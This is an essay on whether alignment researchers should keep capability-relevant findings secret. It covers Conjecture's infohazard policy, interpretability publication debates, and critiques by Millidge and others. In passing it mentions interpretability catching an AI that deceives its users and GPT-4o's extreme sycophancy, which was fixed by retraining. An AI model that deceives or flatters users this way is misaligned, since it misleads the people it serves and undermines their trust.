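Conjecture expected some of its alignment research to turn up ways of making AI more powerful. Its policy covered only information of this kind, not anything merely embarrassing. Code or theories that could speed up training were obvious cases. Staff also had to hide that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a published technique for faster training. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because rivals might take the company's interest as a sign that the technique was worth trying.

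Suppose a researcher on a public project realises that an experiment might show how to train networks faster. Under the policy, the researcher should assume the idea is dangerous and speak privately to the project's leader or the infohazard coordinator, Leahy. The leader and coordinator then discuss what the project covers, who already knows about it and who needs to. They classify it as secret (only named individuals may know about it), private (certain groups may know) or public. Anyone could ask Leahy to open a secret project, and he had to justify any refusal.

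If they make a project secret, they write an access document listing everyone who knows about it and any details those people may share more widely. Existing files go into a restricted folder, and the team talks in person where possible to avoid leaving written traces. Team members may tell colleagues only that they have a secret project, which is close to the rule Taylor wished MIRI had used.

A member who wants to bring in a colleague first speaks to the project's leader and then gives the rest of the team a chance to object. Leahy settles any disagreement and can veto even a unanimous choice. If the team later wants to make the project private, every member and Leahy must agree. To make it public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as the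 outsiders, but had not yet confirmed anyone.

Conjecture defended the short access lists with some arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has probability p of keeping every secret, and their lapses are independent, the chance that all of them do so is p^30. That is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and 4% at 90%. With a list of five people who are each 95% reliable, the chance is 77%, slightly better than with 30 people who are each 99% reliable. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse, although most of these leaks would be accidental.

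The calculation leaves out what the company loses when the other 25 people can't contribute. Conjecture acknowledged this loss elsewhere in the policy, saying that asking many people about one's work helps a lot and that nearly all ideas are useful only as input to other people's thinking.

### Objections and safeguards

Commenters on the policy worried most about speed. Each person who learns a secret gains a veto over making it private, so larger teams will find it harder to release anything, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a team of five will agree 59% of the time and a team of ten only 35%. One commenter suggested giving the decision to a single owner, or requiring several objections to block a release. The same person expected outside reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days, and suggested asking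 them to promise an answer within a month.

Leahy could become a bottleneck. If he was slow to answer, teams might put off consulting people who could help them, so the commenter proposed deadlines, such as two days for a request to add someone to a secret project. Because only Leahy knew everything, he would also have nobody with whom he could discuss the company's whole strategy. The commenter suggested telling a second person all the secrets.

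The policy put some limits on Leahy's power. Senior leaders had to follow the same rules as everyone else, and anyone who deliberately leaked a secret would lose their job. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, but had to explain the decision to everyone who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, the next person in line of succession would judge the case, possibly with outside help. Conjecture also promised leniency for honest mistakes, so that people would report them quickly. These rules offered some protection against unfair dismissal, but much less against excessive secrecy, because Leahy needed a good reason to refuse a secret project, while those who wanted to release one needed everyone's consent.

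Conjecture was unusually frank about the emotional strain of secrecy. Most of its employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues, and much of their conversation was about work. Under its policy, employees should embrace the difficulty, and the company should generally avoid hiring people who struggled to keep secrets. Conjecture also recognised that isolated or stressed employees were more likely to leak, so it considered giving people some open work alongside their secret projects, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project for support. It guaranteed neither, but two employees volunteered to listen to colleagues' concerns in confidence.

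Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter at a company-wide meeting, where employees could say what had gone well or badly. It did not promise to publish these reviews. One reader asked for a public update after about six months, but saw that Conjecture might struggle to give one without leaking something. Conjecture had published the policy partly so that others could hold it to account. They could criticise its rules, but would have to rely on what Conjecture chose to tell them about how well it followed them.

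## Whether to publish ideas that could speed up AI, and what secrecy does to judgement

Managers at MIRI and Conjecture could decide what to release, but an independent alignment researcher with a dangerous-looking idea had to decide alone. In 2020 the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy called for a shared policy that would set criteria for publishing, specify whom to ask for advice, and explain what to do with a result that seemed dangerous. She thought researchers should publish most results for the time being, because no single group was likely to reach safe AGI by itself. The case for secrecy would grow stronger if one group came close.

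One commenter objected that alignment researchers shouldn't write such guidelines without the machine learning researchers whose work was under discussion. Kosoy replied that she wanted rules for her own research, and that the wider AI community was the group she wanted to withhold things from. Another commenter suggested starting with a list of useful articles and trusted people willing to give advice in confidence.

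Advisers would still have found it hard to predict the effects of publication. Ezell and Richardson, who reviewed other fields with a history of dual-use research, point out that AI findings can contribute indirectly to catastrophic risks, for example by increasing hype or worsening a race between developers. In 2022 people were still arguing about OpenAI's 2020 paper on its large language model GPT-3. Some thought the paper was a hazard because it showed rivals that much larger models were worth building. Others thought it had made safety research possible by showing researchers what kind of system they needed to study.

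Both sides could be right, since the same news reached both groups. Technical details are somewhat different, because a safety researcher can learn a lot from a model's behaviour without knowing its exact training settings, which are more useful to someone building a rival. But case studies of similar models suggest that leading labs had a strong incentive to publish such details, perhaps because they made the results more credible, and that publishing them significantly helped the technology spread.

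In 2023 the AI company Anthropic said that it treated no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It said staff weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sent difficult cases through a formal infohazard review. The company would not discuss in detail what it regarded as safe, because it thought that would be irresponsible. Outsiders therefore had less to check than they did with Conjecture, which had published its rules. One commenter later expected Anthropic's policy to be good, but wasn't confident without seeing it.

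### The case of interpretability

Interpretability was the hardest case, because many alignment researchers considered it essential. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program from its machine code. Someone who could do this might catch a system deceiving its users, but might also see how to build a more powerful one.

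Soares argued in 2023 that the field's researchers would need to work privately by the time they came across serious capabilities insights. He expected those insights to come before the field understood AI systems well enough to make a real difference to safety, if it ever did. He proposed a network spanning several organisations, whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

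He conceded that closing the field would hinder its growth, which he considered important, and he guessed that it was not yet close to such insights. He also allowed that public research might in principle bring AGI sooner and still improve humanity's chances, though he doubted that it would. He thought it much more important to stop people publishing outright capabilities research. His main aim was to keep open the possibility that some interpretability work should be private, and he left individual researchers to weigh the downsides.

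The same year, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan suggested that those researchers judge a result by how much it helps alignment relative to how much it helps capabilities. They wrote that an interpretability finding could help capabilities by directly improving a network, inspiring someone else's improvement, or giving engineers a tool that speeds up their experiments. Finding another example of a known mechanism carried very little risk by this test, but a fundamental insight into how networks work carried much more because it could change how people design them.

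Hobbhahn and Chan suggested matching the audience to the risk. A researcher could send a private document to a few trusted people, post on an alignment forum, release a preprint or submit to a conference, with each option reaching more people who don't care about alignment than the last. They also warned that a few findings have most of the impact, so five harmless publications don't show that a sixth, more important one will be safe. They advised anyone unsure to ask a more senior researcher, and told beginners not to worry much about a first project.

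The test is hard to apply because, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged, the benefits to safety and capabilities probably rise together. Better tools reveal more about a network, which helps people make it both safer and more capable. Several researchers they consulted therefore thought the decision should come earlier, when people choose what to research. Stephen Casper thought that if work was too risky to publish, it was often better not to do it. Neel Nanda cared more about which research people chose than about publication rules, and strongly opposed secrecy because the field was still bad at interpretability and needed to grow.

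In the comments, the first argument for publishing was that very few people worked on interpretability and very many on capabilities, so a published finding would speed up interpretability proportionally more. Another was that someone who wasn't trying to make networks more powerful was unlikely to do so by accident, because many people were trying and finding it difficult.

The opposing argument was that understanding and capability belong to "one tech tree". One commenter imagined a tool that revealed how AlphaGo, the Go-playing AI, chose its moves, in enough detail for a programmer to rewrite it by hand. The commenter thought alignment needed roughly this depth of understanding, which would also show people how to build stronger systems. On this view, existing tools were safe to publish only because they revealed so little, which also limited their use for alignment. If this is right,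 the lack of harm so far is weak evidence of what will happen when the field succeeds.

The blogger 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they imagine one big insight solving interpretability. A small group could perhaps keep such an insight to itself. But interpretability research also produces software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain and fix small faults. 1a3orn would rather have capabilities arrive six months sooner, with tools that let everyone easily look inside their models, than have the delay without the tools. This is a good argument for publishing tools, but it applies less to the fundamental insights that worried Soares, which people can use without shared software.

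### What the H3 paper showed

H3, a design for language models published in December 2022, gave both sides a real example. Most language models use attention, which compares every word in a passage with the others, so the computation grows with the square of the passage's length, n². H3 largely replaced attention with a method whose computation grows with n log n. Going from 1,000 words to 32,000 multiplies n² by 1,024 but n log n by only about 48, so the new method could make it practical to process much longer passages.

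H3's designers drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier use of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. A later design called Hyena built on H3 and drew on the same research. People on Twitter worried about this, which helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan to write their post.

Chan thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much. As far as he knew, no capability gain credited to interpretability had contributed to a leading model or lasted as models grew. He added that few gains of any kind last, so each case provides little evidence, though a single lasting one could matter enormously. Another commenter replied that interpretability had done just as little for alignment. The only new alignment method from it that they could name was steering a model by adding to its internal activity. They recommended studying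 the values of AI models, because those findings would be less useful to people who only wanted more power.

Later evidence weakens the claim that interpretability doesn't help capabilities. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several cases where analysing networks improved them. In 2013 researchers used a new method of analysis to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Research on induction heads led to better architectures such as H3, and another discovery about networks' internal workings improved image models. Potts also credits years of research on attention with fundamental improvements. However, he counts informal analysis as interpretability, and capabilities researchers would have done much of that anyway. His examples show that interpretability can advance capabilities, as Soares feared, but not how much sooner any advance came because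 alignment researchers published.

Potts was less impressed by the gains in safety, which he thought came mostly from testing models' behaviour and adjusting their training. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of its inner workings. This supports the commenter's complaint that interpretability mainly benefited capabilities, although Potts remained optimistic about its long-term value for safety.

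### Deferring to other people's fears

Researchers who disagree about how AI might become dangerous will also disagree about what is safe to say. In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (December 2023), Thane Ruthenis proposed that when a colleague confides an idea they consider an exfohazard (information that is dangerous if it spreads), the listener should keep it private even if they find it trivial or absurd. Ruthenis reasoned that somebody's view of AI risk is roughly correct, but that it probably looks unconvincing to nearly everyone else. If people repeat whatever they consider harmless, they will eventually leak something that is dangerous on the correct view, or researchers will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them.

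As an exception to the rule, people may discuss anything they already knew or later discovered for themselves, so that hearing a secret never makes them more likely to spread it. Ruthenis gave the example of a stranger who announces that birds are an exfohazard, and argued that nobody should have to stop mentioning birds as a result.

One reader thought the rule gave anyone a veto. If Alice described her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, considered it dangerous, her listener would have to keep quiet. Ruthenis replied that only the person who passed on the idea could restrict it. The reader accepted this and suggested stating the rule in terms of time, so that listeners should not repeat something before the date they would otherwise have learned it.

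The restatement answers the objection about Bob, but nobody can be certain when they would have had an idea on their own. Ruthenis also admitted that a half-remembered secret might lead someone to rediscover it and then wrongly think they were free to share it. The rule also causes a problem when the idea is bad, because a listener who knows why it fails cannot publish a refutation, so other people may go on treating it as dangerous.

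### Millidge's critique

Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, focused on this problem in an August 2023 critique. He agreed that infohazards exist and that someone who found a way to train AI a hundred times faster should generally not share it. But he had come to think that alignment researchers kept far too much secret, and that secrecy stopped them from noticing this.

His argument starts with someone who has an idea for improving AI and decides it is too dangerous to share. Nobody outside can tell them that it's wrong or already known. Even a well-informed listener often can't judge a machine learning idea without trying it, because many clever ideas fail and some that sound stupid succeed. But experiments take a lot of work, and colleagues may disapprove of them as capabilities research.

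People who don't intend to use an idea also have little reason to search the literature for it. Millidge wrote that he had often heard of supposedly dangerous ideas that turned out to have been public for years, with very mixed results. Researchers rarely publish failures, so an idea that seems to be missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned. Someone who never learns that their idea has already been tried will overrate it and conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to come up with.

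People who claim to be withholding a powerful idea gain status from the claim. They appear clever enough to have discovered it and responsible enough to hide it, and nobody can show otherwise without seeing the idea. Access to secrets can become a mark of rank inside an organisation. Leaders can defend a decision by citing reasons they aren't free to share, and a cynical leader could use the same excuse to isolate staff or threaten whistleblowers.

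Millidge thinks that showing secrets to a few trusted experts, as Conjecture planned, would not fix this. The experts would soon have too much to review, and most of the insights alignment needs will probably come from other people. If new results had been shown only to those who were machine learning experts in 2012, almost everyone who has advanced the field since would have been shut out.

Millidge wanted people to call an idea infohazardous only if they had strong evidence that it met four conditions:

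- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- Machine learning researchers don't already know about it.
- It has no implications for safety and is purely about capabilities.

One commenter in *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, thought these conditions might have improved matters where Millidge worked but were wrong as a general rule, because a dangerous idea may not work yet. Early rockets, for example, would have performed worse than aeroplanes for years, and an inventor who solved the problem of rocket fuel would have had nothing impressive to show for it. The commenter worried most about obscure theories of how the brain works, each of which might supply one piece of a design for AGI.

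The same commenter thought the decision should depend on the speaker and the audience. People will probably ignore an unknown person who names the next breakthrough, even if that person is right, while a famous researcher giving a conference speech may redirect the field. If capabilities researchers will soon publish the idea themselves, an alignment researcher can work on something else and wait, and loses little by doing so if the idea turns out to be worthless.

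Millidge's second and fourth conditions are the hardest to defend. Someone could meet the second only by building and testing the thing they fear, or having another person do it. The fourth would exempt any interpretability result with a use in safety, however much it helped capabilities. His first and third conditions are more useful, because a literature search and a confidential conversation with an experienced engineer would catch many overrated ideas without anyone having to publish them.

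Other commenters disputed his view that science advances through the work of many people. They cited Claude Shannon, who developed the central results of information theory when apparently nobody else was close to finding them. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with him, produced the first efficient error-correcting code soon afterwards. A sceptic replied that few people had yet faced the problems Shannon worked on, and that others would have solved them before long. The disagreement matters because withholding an idea delays capabilities only if other people are unlikely to find it soon.

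Another anecdote in the discussion concerned chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Someone who admitted to having no inside knowledge had heard that people at Conjecture thought of this and judged it infohazardous shortly before other researchers published it. If so, they were right that the idea was powerful, which doesn't fit the pattern Millidge described, but keeping it secret achieved almost nothing.

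Millidge's account relies mostly on his own observations. He didn't say how many secret ideas he later heard, or give examples that readers could check. When a LessWrong reader asked for examples, the only specific one offered was the story about Conjecture. Montazeri's critique of biosecurity also relied heavily on private conversations. These observations may not be representative, and secrecy makes better evidence hard to collect.

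### Whether secrecy corrupts institutions

In 1989 Arthur Kantrowitz, the physicist Bostrom quotes on the privileges of insiders, made a broader argument about secrecy while writing about military technology. Researchers on a secret project, he argued, can't call on outside experts to settle a dispute as they could in open science, so the dispute tends to become political. Errors then survive if powerful people have staked their prestige or money on them. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism. He thought these habits would spread through an institution until it performed worse than an open one.

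He conceded that secrecy can work well for a short time. People who join a secret project in an emergency bring the habits of open science, and the emergency discourages them from abusing their position. This would explain the success of the Manhattan Project. The danger is that early success leads everyone to keep the secrecy after its benefits have faded.

A review on the Effective Altruism Forum found the argument plausible but noted that Kantrowitz gave few examples and cited even fewer sources. Private companies also develop products in secret without obviously decaying. Gregory Lewis, who had urged discretion in biosecurity, agreed in the comments that secrecy has drawbacks but saw no sign that they steadily worsen. America's National Security Agency and its defence contractors had worked in secret for decades, and he didn't think they looked dramatically worse in the 1980s than in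 the 1950s. He acknowledged that bigger budgets might have hidden a decline.

Lewis's examples are a fair challenge to Kantrowitz's argument, which depends on decay over time. They are a weaker challenge to Millidge's, which requires only that an untested idea stays untested. An intelligence agency can also try its secret methods on real codes and find out whether they work, but an alignment researcher who declines to test an idea because that would be capabilities work gets no correction from outsiders or experiments.

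### Publication in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now do much of the AI safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how this work has moved from universities to the companies and to better-funded non-profits. As a result, the organisations that decide whether a safety finding is too dangerous to release often have a commercial interest in the decision.

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall compare AI developers with tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies. They argue that developers often control how evidence about the risks of their systems is produced and shared, and may have incentives to conceal or distort it. Auditors, regulators and insurers need that evidence. This resembles Millidge's warning about leaders who cite secret reasons, but here the people denied information include those responsible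 for oversight.

Some safety researchers have found a new reason for discretion. AI models learn from text on the internet, so a public description of a new way for AI to cause harm may end up in a future model's training data. Hobbhahn and Chan had listed this as a minor concern in 2023. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses whether people should send such ideas only to those well placed to act on them. If they did, researchers outside the major organisations would know less about the dangers that leading groups take most seriously, and the leading groups would lose whatever forum users could have told them.

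Other researchers are trying to bring in more outside criticism. *An alignment journal features and policies* describes plans to recruit reviewers from the entire research community. The reviewers would discuss each submission confidentially and anonymously, and the journal would normally publish their names if it accepted the paper. Before the public saw their work, authors would get the expert criticism that Millidge found missing. They would have to be willing to show the work to strangers and to publish it if it was accepted.
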